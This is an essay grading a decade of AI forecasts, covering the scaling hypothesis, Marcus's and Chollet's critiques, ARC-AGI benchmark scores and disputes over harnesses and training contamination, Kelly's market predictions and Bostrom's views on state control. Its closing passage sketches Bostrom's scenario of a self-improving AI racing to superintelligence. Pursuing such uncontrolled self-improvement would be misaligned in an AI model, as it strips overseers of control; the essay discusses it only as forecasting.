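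In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained a network with 4.9 million parameters to predict the next character in Wikipedia articles, newspaper stories and research papers. They thought it might be the largest and deepest neural network anyone had trained. When they gave it "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon became incoherent. They suggested that with a far bigger network, "brute force alone" might be enough to do much better.

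This guess was remarkable because their own results gave it little support. They measured error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next character. Training on ten times as much text reduced the error on Wikipedia only from 1.60 to 1.55, and a file-compression program did better, at 1.51. They thought their network had already learned most of what it could, for its size, from the smaller dataset. GPT-3 had about 36,000 times as many parameters as their network.

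Sutskever did not treat text prediction as the obvious way forward in the following years. While he worked at Google, he told the interviewer David Beyer that no important application yet benefited much from unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data. He was sure it would matter but couldn't say what its goal should be, which turned out to be text prediction, the goal he had used in 2011.

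Yann LeCun was more definite about unsupervised learning. In a conference lecture in December 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. He reasoned that a reward gives a machine very little information, perhaps only that it lost, after an entire game, and that a label gives only slightly more. A machine that has to predict part of its own input gets a detailed correction from every word or video frame.

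LeCun's claim that AI systems would learn mostly by predicting raw data was one of the decade's best forecasts of method, and he made it while DeepMind and OpenAI were concentrating on reinforcement learning. Leading models do learn most of what they know this way. The forecast is graded a partial hit because his favourite example was video rather than text, and because reinforcement learning has since become much more than the minor addition he described.

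### How predicting text could lead to reasoning

Gwern gives the clearest explanation of why a task as dull as predicting text should produce general ability. An untrained network needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare reduces this to about 5. Learning spelling reduces it to between 3 and 4, learning which words tend to occur together to just under 3, and learning grammar to about 2. Gwern estimates that people need about 0.7 bits per character.

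Once a network has learned spelling and grammar, better prediction requires knowledge of how the world works. Each further gain is small and hard to get. A network that chooses between "he" and "she" at random scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always chooses correctly. To remove the remaining errors, the network has to predict that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or that a character who died ten sentences ago won't speak.

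This explains why text prediction might work, but it doesn't show how much text or compute would be enough. Gwern says he found the argument unconvincing for this reason. It might have taken more text than people have ever written, or the networks might have stopped improving long before they learned to reason. GPT-3 removed much of his doubt. It was 117 times as large as OpenAI's previous model, and it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that.

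### How the models of 2026 work

Companies keep many details of their best models secret, but open-weight developers publish much more, and the basic training method is well known. Developers first train a transformer to predict an enormous amount of text and code, and usually images too. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

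A further stage uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024, and reported that its results improved both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning about each question. Developers also let models use tools such as web search and run the code they write.

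In 2020, Gwern had similarly wondered whether people would soon be discussing a huge transformer trained on text, video and other data as the core of a reinforcement-learning system that practised thousands of tasks, including coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes."

Whether this is still "just scaling" depends on how broadly the phrase is defined. In Sutton's broad sense it is, because every stage is a general method that improves with more compute, and nobody had to write down the rules of grammar or a theory of reasoning. Scale also made the later stages possible, because a network can't learn by trial and error if it never produces a right answer.

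Developers had to invent the later stages of training, and they need people to write examples, judge answers and design problems. This differs from scaling in the strong sense of Gwern's essay, in which people simply train ever larger networks and the abilities follow. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) quotes Sutskever himself saying that the first stage, pre-training, "will unquestionably end", because the internet's supply of new text is limited while computing power keeps growing.

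Sutton wanted machines that could make discoveries as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered. But language models began as an extreme example of the second kind, because they were trained on what people had written.

### Better algorithms or more compute

Gwern's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), attributes the progress of deep learning almost entirely to hardware and to making better use of it. He offers no measurement, and "better use" includes much of what other people call better algorithms. His one telling example is the years researchers spent on programs that searched automatically for better network designs, an effort he considers wasted compared with enlarging a standard network.

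The usual measurement asks how much compute a training run needs to reach a fixed score. In 2024, researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that for language models this amount had been halving about every eight months since 2012, so that algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. At the six-month doubling that 1a3orn reports for 2012 to 2020, compute for training runs became four times as large each year. The two effects multiply:

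2.8 × 4 ≈ 11 times as much effective compute per year

Measured in doublings, that is 1.5 a year from algorithms and 2 from compute, so compute supplied about 57% of the growth.

A late 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT casts doubt on such a neat division. They started from an estimate that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, then removed individual improvements from small networks to see how much worse the networks became. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research still left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from replacing older recurrent networks, like the one Sutskever used in 2011, with transformers, a change that helps more in larger training runs.

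The transformer's value therefore depends on compute, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone. This also weakens the time-traveller argument that papers mattered more than chips, because on the computers of 2008 the transformer would have looked like a modest improvement. Baidu's team concluded that a better design lowers the error curve without making it steeper, but they did not test transformers, which were six months old when the team published.

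The effects of compute and better algorithms are also hard to separate because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. A measurement based on text prediction is of little use for assessing reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which produced many of the gains after 2024.

### Did a few people foresee it?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern writes that nobody in 2010 would have predicted the next ten years of deep learning except "a few diehard connectionists" (supporters of neural networks) whom their colleagues dismissed as fanatics. He names Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Dario Amodei (who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic). He adds that everything was easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people.

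The documents support a weaker claim. Sutskever did write in 2011 that size alone might be enough, and he repeated the idea for years. But he told the interviewer Byron Reese that he didn't know when computers would match people, and he had doubts about what unsupervised learning was for. Moravec, a roboticist, had predicted human-level machines in the 2020s by extrapolating the falling price of computing. Gwern himself later said that Moravec had underrated the importance of training and expected too much of robots. Amodei had published little on the subject.

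In a later comment, Gwern called Legg the only person who had been right about deep learning's prospects and timing, but said that even Legg was right partly for bad reasons. Legg's confidence came half from the growth of computing and half from excitement about neuroscience, as his own 2009 post shows. DeepMind has since abandoned most of the research that neuroscience inspired, so Legg deserves less credit than the accuracy of his date alone suggests.

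Gwern drew up his list after GPT-3, when it was easy to find five people whose predictions seemed right. Judging whether a belief in large neural networks was a good guide would also require counting the people who held it in earlier decades and expected success far too soon. Most importantly, Gwern concedes that he knows of no one who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

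Two of the five, Sutskever and Amodei, were at OpenAI and could help make the forecast come true. DeepMind also had enough compute. By Gwern's figures, it had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days on AlphaGo Zero in 2017, about half of what GPT-3 took three years later. Gwern argues that DeepMind thought it still had to find the right algorithms piece by piece, while Sutskever and Amodei believed that a simple method would work if someone made it big enough. OpenAI ran the experiment first because of that belief.

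| Claim | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Errors will keep falling predictably as data and networks grow | Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Hit |
| General methods that use more compute will beat built-in human knowledge | Sutton, 2019 | Hit |
| Most learning will be unsupervised, and reinforcement learning will be a small addition | LeCun, 2016 | Partial hit |
| One system will learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language by the end of 2019 | Legg, 2011 | Miss |
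| Human-level AI will probably arrive between 2018 and 2036 | Legg, 2009 | Unresolved |
| Human-level AI has a better than 10% chance of needing no fundamentally new ideas | Christiano, 2016 | Unresolved |
| Near-term AGI is a serious possibility | Sutskever, 2018 | Too vague to grade |

People who believed in scaling could still be wrong about how companies would respond to it. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their plans because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. By 2022 several had built rivals to it. That year he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and OpenAI's competitors rushed to release their own chatbots. Gwern has since called this his most important wrong prediction.

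## The view that deep learning would need something more

Gwern argued that neural networks would become generally capable with more size and training. During the same years, several psychologists, computer scientists and defence officials argued that engineers would have to add something the networks lacked, though few wanted to abandon deep learning. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, compared the technique to a power screwdriver, a useful tool that doesn't replace hammers and pliers.

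These critics said that the networks of the day failed at certain tasks, and often that larger networks of the same kind would fail too. They also named an ingredient that engineers would have to build in to fix the failures. These three claims need separate grades, because a critic could be right about the networks of 2018 and wrong about all later ones.

### The missing ingredients

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who reviewed Kurzweil's book, was among the first to make the case. Soon after AlexNet's win, he wrote *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012) for *The New Yorker*. He thought networks had no good way to represent causes, draw logical conclusions or learn abstract ideas such as "sibling". He wrote that the most powerful AI systems, such as IBM's Watson, used techniques like deep learning as one element among many.

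Marcus's reasons went back to an experiment from 1997, which he described again in 2018. He trained small networks to copy numbers, using only even numbers, and then tested them on both even and odd ones. Each network received a number in binary, as a row of units that were on or off, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. The networks copied some even numbers that weren't in their training data, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network output 14. Adding units or layers didn't help.

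This happens because the unit for 1 is always off in an even number, so training teaches the network to keep that output off and doesn't teach it to connect the output to the matching input. A person who understands "repeat whatever you get" can apply the rule to any number, because "whatever" is a variable, a placeholder for things not yet seen. Handling such placeholders by fixed rules is called **symbol manipulation**, and ordinary computer programs do it routinely. Marcus thought networks could fill the gaps between their training examples but couldn't go beyond them. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he wrote that building AI would take both deep learning and symbol manipulation.

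Other critics wanted **causal models**, which represent what causes what. Marcus pointed out that taller children know more words, but only because children grow while they learn to talk. A network that learns this correlation doesn't thereby learn that height has no effect on vocabulary. Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that people learn quickly because they build causal models from infancy. Babies expect solid objects to persist and other people to have goals. A child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game can therefore work out which objects are good and which are bad.

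Lake and colleagues allowed that future networks might have these abilities, which engineers could build in or the networks could learn from related tasks. If networks can learn them, Lake and colleagues' view is compatible with Gwern's.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, was most concerned about **learning from few examples**. In *Powerful But Limited*, its director, Prabhakar, divided AI into a first wave of handwritten rules, a second of statistical learning, and a third, still to come, of "contextual adaptation". Her colleague John Launchbury explained the idea in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He said a network needed 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read handwritten digits well, while a child may need one or two. He proposed giving the machine a model of how a hand moves when writing each digit, so that the machine could compare a new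 scrawl with the strokes that would produce it.

Deep learning was also said to lack **common sense**. Marcus gave examples of questions that people can answer without training, such as whether you could make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He knew of nobody who had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Highnam (2019), DARPA's deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the real breakthrough in AI would not come until machines acquired common sense.

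A few critics thought AI needed a body, or at least that a body would provide a better test. Marcus suggested testing whether a robot could put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions without enormous trial and error.

### Marcus's limits and the systems of 2026

In 2018 Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. He argued that it needed too much data, transferred little of what it learned to new situations, had no natural way to handle clauses within clauses, and struggled to infer what a text leaves unstated. He also argued that it was opaque, made little use of existing knowledge, couldn't tell cause from correlation, assumed a stable world, gave answers that nobody could fully trust, and was hard to engineer with.

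Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", and the list was mostly accurate for 2018. Marcus cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on 16 networks that answered questions about a passage of text. When Jia and Liang inserted a distracting sentence into the passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

But Marcus's prediction about **common sense** was wrong. He wrote that such problems lay essentially outside the scope of deep learning and called for "entirely different sorts of tools". The leading models of 2026 easily answer the questions about the shirt and the carrot, and new ones like them. He also proposed an eighth-grade science test as one of several "bolder challenges". In September 2019 the Allen Institute for AI announced that its program Aristo, which relied heavily on language networks, had answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without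 diagrams on such an exam.

Marcus did consider the method that led to this, unsupervised learning, which LeCun was recommending. He wrote that he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". His example was predicting the next frame of a video. Networks trained to predict the next word of a text later learned much of what he thought they would never get from data alone.

His complaint about **data** was half right. He said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an idea from a definition, as people do, and gave the example of an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. By 2020, GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly in a sentence after being given its definition. But models still acquire this ability by training on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million by adolescence.

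The limit on **trust** remains the most accurate. Language models still sometimes invent facts, and careful users check important answers by other means. The claim about **causation** is too vague to grade. Marcus wrote that deep learning could not "inherently" distinguish causation from correlation. A 2026 model can correctly explain that tall children know more words because they are older, but its training data includes many explanations by people who understood the point, so critics can always reply that the ability isn't inherent.

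He also wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". The hedge makes him less wrong, but he was still wrong, since GPT-3 came out only two years later.

A leading model of 2026 can copy any number of reasonable length, including the odd numbers that the earlier networks couldn't copy. But its training data included many odd numbers, so this doesn't show that it can go beyond its training. A supporter of scaling can reply that this doesn't matter, because a big enough training set covers nearly everything people want. Settling the disagreement would require problems that no training set contains.

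### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to write such problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

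His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the input contains several small shapes, and the answer is the shape that appears most often. To find it, the solver has to see groups of coloured squares as objects, notice which are the same, and count them.

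The solver also has to choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right. Chollet allowed three tries, too few for guessing to work, because even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible colourings with ten colours.

He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to approach the test. This was a fair description at the time. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020. The winning program, which was not a neural network, tried combinations of handwritten operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles.

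The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of thirty seconds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner, using handwritten operations | About 20% |
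| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, a language model without reasoning training | About 5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry, a network that trained further on each puzzle | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model | 75.7% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
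| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard set-up | 70.3% |

The 3% comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, and the 37.6% comes from ARC Prize. The two scores for November 2026 are ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

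Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024 but still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that models with only the first stage of training, text prediction, were still doing badly in March 2026. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. The critics were therefore right that larger text predictors would not be enough, but anyone who thought deep learning itself would fail was wrong, because the reasoning models are also deep neural networks.

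High scores may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. Chollet wanted puzzles for which nobody could generate endless training data, but the foundation now thinks developers have generated such data for the first two versions, deliberately or not. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. Part of the foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as numbers, without being told which colour each number stood for, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in the original puzzles.

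ARC-AGI-3 guards against this better, because the hidden games differ deliberately from the public ones. Its scoring is also strict. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

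ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to a game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model saved, while the other, an adapter for OpenAI's models, also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI advertises the higher score in *GPT-6 Astra*. Constantin (2026) is headlined *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

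That headline goes too far. A harness can contain human strategy, and the foundation found that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. But the adapter that OpenAI's model used supplied memory, according to ARC Prize, and human players also keep their memories between moves. Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result from six months earlier.

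The standard run looks less efficient when measured in money. It cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 a game, and most people could finish most of the games in a few minutes.

Chollet's proposed approach did badly. He suggested that a solver might search for short programs in a special language, into which researchers would have to hard-code basic human concepts such as objects and counting. He considered this step critical to progress in general AI. Entries that used handwritten languages won the early contests but never came close to human scores. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for describing each game. Chollet was right that a compact language would help, but a network could develop one without researchers writing it by hand.

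In 2019, Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might be solvable through shortcuts. But in ARC he had supplied a test that could prove him wrong, which few other forecasters of the decade did.

### DARPA's third wave

DARPA (2018) announced that it would put more than $2 billion into new and existing AI programmes over several years, to move beyond second-wave methods. Its director, Steven Walker, said that training had to cover every eventuality, which was "not only costly, but ultimately impossible". Highnam likewise told the senators that collecting and labelling data was prohibitively expensive.

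Both men were thinking of labelled data. A month before Highnam testified, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which learned from unlabelled web pages. Its successors handle many situations their trainers did not foresee, so the forecast that second-wave learning would stall for lack of suitable data was wrong.

DARPA's work on common sense was closer to what happened. One branch of its programme tried to build machines that learn about objects, places and people as infants do. The other aimed to build a store of common sense by "reading from the Web", using manual work, crowdsourcing and machine learning. Language models did get their common sense by reading the web, but through machine learning alone and without a separate store of facts.

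Highnam's statement about the real breakthrough is too vague to grade. He said machines had to "learn or otherwise acquire" common sense, which covers every possible method. The language models acquired theirs during the breakthrough itself.

### Rodney Brooks and his dates

Most critics avoided dates, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dozens of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to see coming. He closed several questions early in an update that summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The grades below are based on events and don't always match his own.

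| Prediction | His date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Hit |
| People agree on the next big thing in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Unresolved |
| A laboratory shows a robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2026 | Hit |
| A robot helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Unresolved, but nearly certain to come true |
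| Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Unresolved, but nearly certain to come true |
| A driverless taxi service in part of a major US city lets passengers choose any start and destination | Not before 2032 | Miss |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Unresolved |

The first of these forecasts came true for the wrong reason. Such stories did appear, including one in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2019, but the era of deep learning was not over. Language models, the obvious candidate for the next big thing, are themselves a form of deep learning.

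Brooks would dispute that his forecast missed. Waymo's cars already take passengers between addresses of their choice with nobody in the driver's seat, but he doesn't consider them truly driverless, because remote workers can give a stuck car instructions. That definition is reasonable, but he relaxed it for the forecast about 50 cities, agreeing to count services like Waymo's. If he applied the relaxed definition throughout, his 2032 forecast would already have failed.

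His record on robots is excellent. He says he has seen no convincing demonstration of a robot that copes with the clutter of real homes, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in them. But "not before" forecasts are easier to get right than they look, because most ambitious technologies arrive late. Someone who said "not for ten years" about everything would do well on robots but would have failed to predict ChatGPT.

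In *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton's essay on general methods, he argued that Sutton had overlooked how much human ingenuity goes into systems that supposedly just learn. His main example was image-recognition networks, whose designers build in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. He also complained about how much data, computing and electricity these systems need, and pointed out that chips were no longer improving as fast as they once had.

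The example is weaker now, because transformers have much less of this knowledge built in and handle images well. The broader point has held up, since people still design the networks, choose the data and write the problems used to train them. But Brooks was mainly arguing about how researchers should count costs, rather than making a forecast.

### Hanson's bust

If deep learning had serious limits, investors would presumably notice. Marcus feared that disappointment over chatbots and driverless cars could bring a sharp downturn for the whole field. Robin Hanson predicted one outright in *This AI boom will also bust* (2016). He compared deep learning to an improvement in pipes that works only for the very largest ones. It would allow dramatic demonstrations but add little to the economy, because most pipes are small.

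He thought deep learning was like that. It needed a great deal of data and skilled staff, so it suited only the biggest prediction problems. Most firms had small problems and would do better to clean up their data and fit a straight line to it. People in the business told him that, in the areas with most of the value, most attempts to use the new methods produced less than the old ones would have. He concluded that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on hopes of remaking the world economy within two decades.

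Hanson's description of 2016 was probably right. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *This AI boom will also bust* had spent a summer working on neural networks and agreed with him, saying that with good training data the older method would have worked just as well, and faster. But Hanson assumed that every firm would have to build its own network for its own problem. Instead, a few companies each trained one very general network and rented it out. A small shop with no data and no specialists can now use one to answer customers or sort invoices.

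Another reader in that discussion asked whether the boom would end in a bust or give way to more general systems that needed less supervision and less data. This was the better question, but the general systems that followed needed far more data.

Hanson also argued from history, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the boom did not look different from earlier ones, all of which had ended. Ten years after his post, AI companies are making computing commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast of a bust was wrong, and a crash in 2027 wouldn't make it right, because he said "soon". His claim that deep learning can't remake the world economy within two decades is unresolved until 2036.

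### Are tools the missing ingredient?

The critics can reasonably reply that the leading AI systems of 2026 are more than neural networks. These systems write and run programs, search the web, and try many solutions, discarding the failures. They write some of their mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a separate program checks every step by fixed rules. Ordinary programs and proof checkers both manipulate symbols. On this view, deep learning succeeded only after engineers connected it to the symbol manipulation that Marcus had said it lacked.

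GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence for this reply. ARC Prize found that when the model met an unfamiliar game, it wrote down how the game worked as compact logical rules and used them to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate symbolic models of the world.

He deserves part of the credit he claims, because making text predictors bigger did not remove their need for help from tools or search. But in his 2018 article, the network would handle perception and a symbolic system would handle inference and abstraction. The systems of 2026 work almost the other way round. The network chooses a strategy, finds the argument and writes the program, and the symbolic tool carries out the calculation or checks for mistakes.

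Astra's network also produced its logical rules. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, no engineer wrote them or gave the model a special module for variables. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it gave models no tools during official tests, though it admitted that a company could be running hidden tools behind its own service. If Astra used none, a neural network learned to manipulate symbols, which Marcus doubted training alone could achieve.

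A laboratory that took Marcus's advice in 2018 would have spent its money on new hybrid designs, while the laboratories that got ahead spent theirs on larger text predictors and added tools later, once the networks were good enough to use them. Search doesn't count against the believers in scaling either, since Sutton had named search and learning as the two methods that make the best use of computing power.

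The distinction between a network and its additions also keeps changing. The foundation points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a trick that outsiders used to get better answers from GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and trained it into o1. A critic in 2022 could have called such reasoning an external aid, but by 2024 the network had learned to do it.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Who made it | Grade |
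|---|---|---|---|
| Networks need huge amounts of data and are easy to fool | Networks of the day | Marcus, 2018 | Hit |
| No existing machine-learning method can approach ARC | Networks of the day | Chollet, 2019 | Hit |
| Deep learning is approaching a wall | Larger networks | Marcus, 2018 | Miss |
| Common sense lies outside the scope of deep learning | Larger networks | Marcus, 2018 | Miss |
| AI will need both deep learning and symbol manipulation | Cure | Marcus, 2018 | Partial hit |
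| Solving ARC will take a language with hand-coded human concepts | Cure | Chollet, 2019 | Miss |
| Human-like machines will need causal models, which they may build in or learn | Cure | Lake and colleagues, 2016 | Too vague to grade |

Marcus's remaining objection concerns work that no program can check. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and calls the robustness of its symbolic models the key question. The foundation gave a reason for similar doubts in its ARC-AGI-3 paper, arguing that reasoning models do well where the network already has knowledge of the field and where training can reward exactly correct answers, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can score a business plan, a friend's advice or a robot's help getting someone out of bed that way.

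## Companies, governments or universities: who would build it

In his 2016 post predicting a bust, Hanson overlooked the possibility that a few companies would train general networks and rent them out. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had described that business in a 2014 article. He was one of the few writers from the period who predicted how many builders there would be and explained why. Other forecasters expected governments to seize the leading project, hoped that a non-profit could keep up with Google, or warned that China would overtake the United States.

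### Kelly's two or three providers

Kelly (2014) wrote in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* that AI would resemble Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers over the internet. Customers would buy as much machine intelligence as they needed, as they do electricity, and the next 10,000 start-ups would add AI to existing products. He expected an "oligarchy of two or three large, general-purpose cloud-based commercial intelligences".

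Kelly reasoned that the more people use an AI, the smarter it gets, and the smarter it gets, the more people use it, until no newcomer can catch the leader. In *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, on his website, he called this a network effect and stated the forecast more firmly, saying there would be only two or three major providers.

Kelly was right that companies would sell AI as a service. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. For 45 of them, customers send requests to a model running on the provider's computers, which was the most common form of release. "General-purpose" was also a good guess, given that Kelly's main example, IBM's Watson, was a collection of separate programs. He was less right that AI would be "supremely boring" and almost invisible, because people now talk to chatbots directly.

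The prediction about the number of providers was partly right. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI led the rankings in November 2026, but several other companies sell models that are only somewhat weaker, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

The predicted feedback loop, in which use makes an AI smarter and so keeps newcomers from catching up, did not hold. By Kelly's figures, 1.2 billion people were already using Google's search engine in 2014, yet OpenAI, which didn't exist then, made the first chatbot to become widely popular. OpenAI then had the most users, but Anthropic, founded in 2021 with none, caught up with it.

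Kelly described Watson as always learning, with each copy immediately sharing what it learned with all the others. A language model doesn't work like this, because its connection strengths normally stay fixed while people use it. Developers train later models on some of their users' conversations and ratings. But most of the training material is text, or problems that a computer can check, and a company can get both without any customers.

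Fixed costs explain the small number of leaders better. If a model costs F to develop and c a year to run for each customer, then with N customers

first-year cost per customer = F/N + c

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $1 billion and c is $20. A company with 100 million customers spends $30 on each, while a company with one million spends $1,020. The larger company can charge less or put more money into its next model. This advantage leaves room for only a few providers, but a newcomer can enter if its investors are willing to pay F up front, as Anthropic's were.

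### Kelly's date for Google

Kelly also predicted that by 2024 Google's main product would be AI rather than search, and that its AI would be unrivalled. At a party around 2002, he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what the point of free web search was, and Page answered, "Oh, we're really making an AI." Kelly concluded that Google was using search to improve its AI, because each query and click helped train it.

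Neither had happened by 2024. Search still brought in about 57% of the revenue of Google's parent company that year. Kelly had put the figure for Google at 80% a decade earlier. Google's AI also had strong rivals.

Kelly moved the date to 2026 in his 2016 book *The Inevitable*, and Quotewise's *By 2026, Google's main product will not be search but AI* records the new prediction. A book excerpt in *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Kelly, 2016) shows that his argument hardly changed. Two years had passed, but the predicted date was still ten years away. Scott Alexander suspected the survey respondents of the same habit.

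The later version is too vague to grade. Wired's *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search* (2026) describes a search engine that now writes its own answers with AI. Readers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether that is a search product or an AI product.

### Bostrom and the state

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a few months before Kelly's article, said that AI might take a very large research programme or only a small group, depending on the design, and did not rule out a lone hacker. A system with many parts that engineers had to tune together and then fill with knowledge would need a big project. A simple system that depended on getting a few principles right might be within reach of a small team, especially if earlier researchers had published their work.

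The basic design of 2026's AI systems is simple and public, but training them takes a vast amount of compute. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes Bostrom as writing that AI research "requires only a personal computer". Bostrom inferred that governments would find AI projects harder to monitor than brain emulation, which needs expensive equipment. But a leading AI project now needs buildings full of chips and enough power to run them, so it is hard to hide.

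Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators, but the US military directed it. He thought governments would probably seek similar control over AI by trying to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to a rapid rise to superintelligence. He thought intelligence agencies weren't looking very hard for such projects in 2014, but would probably look harder once respected scientists believed that superintelligence might be near.

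Carrigan finds this politically naive, partly because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology firms were not already involved in national security. The criticism is fair, because a government that buys from a company, regulates it and controls its access to chips has less need to own it. Companies still owned the leading projects in December 2026, but Bostrom's forecast is unresolved because it concerns a moment that no government has yet declared.

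He was more exact about the gaps between rivals, measuring how long the second superpower took to match the first in six Cold War technologies.

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years were typical. Raschka puts the gap for the best open-weight models at about three months, near the bottom of this range.

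Bostrom argued that a short lead could still be decisive. He imagined an AI that takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its rival got to the self-improving stage. With a three-month lead, it would reach superintelligence just as the rival got to that stage.

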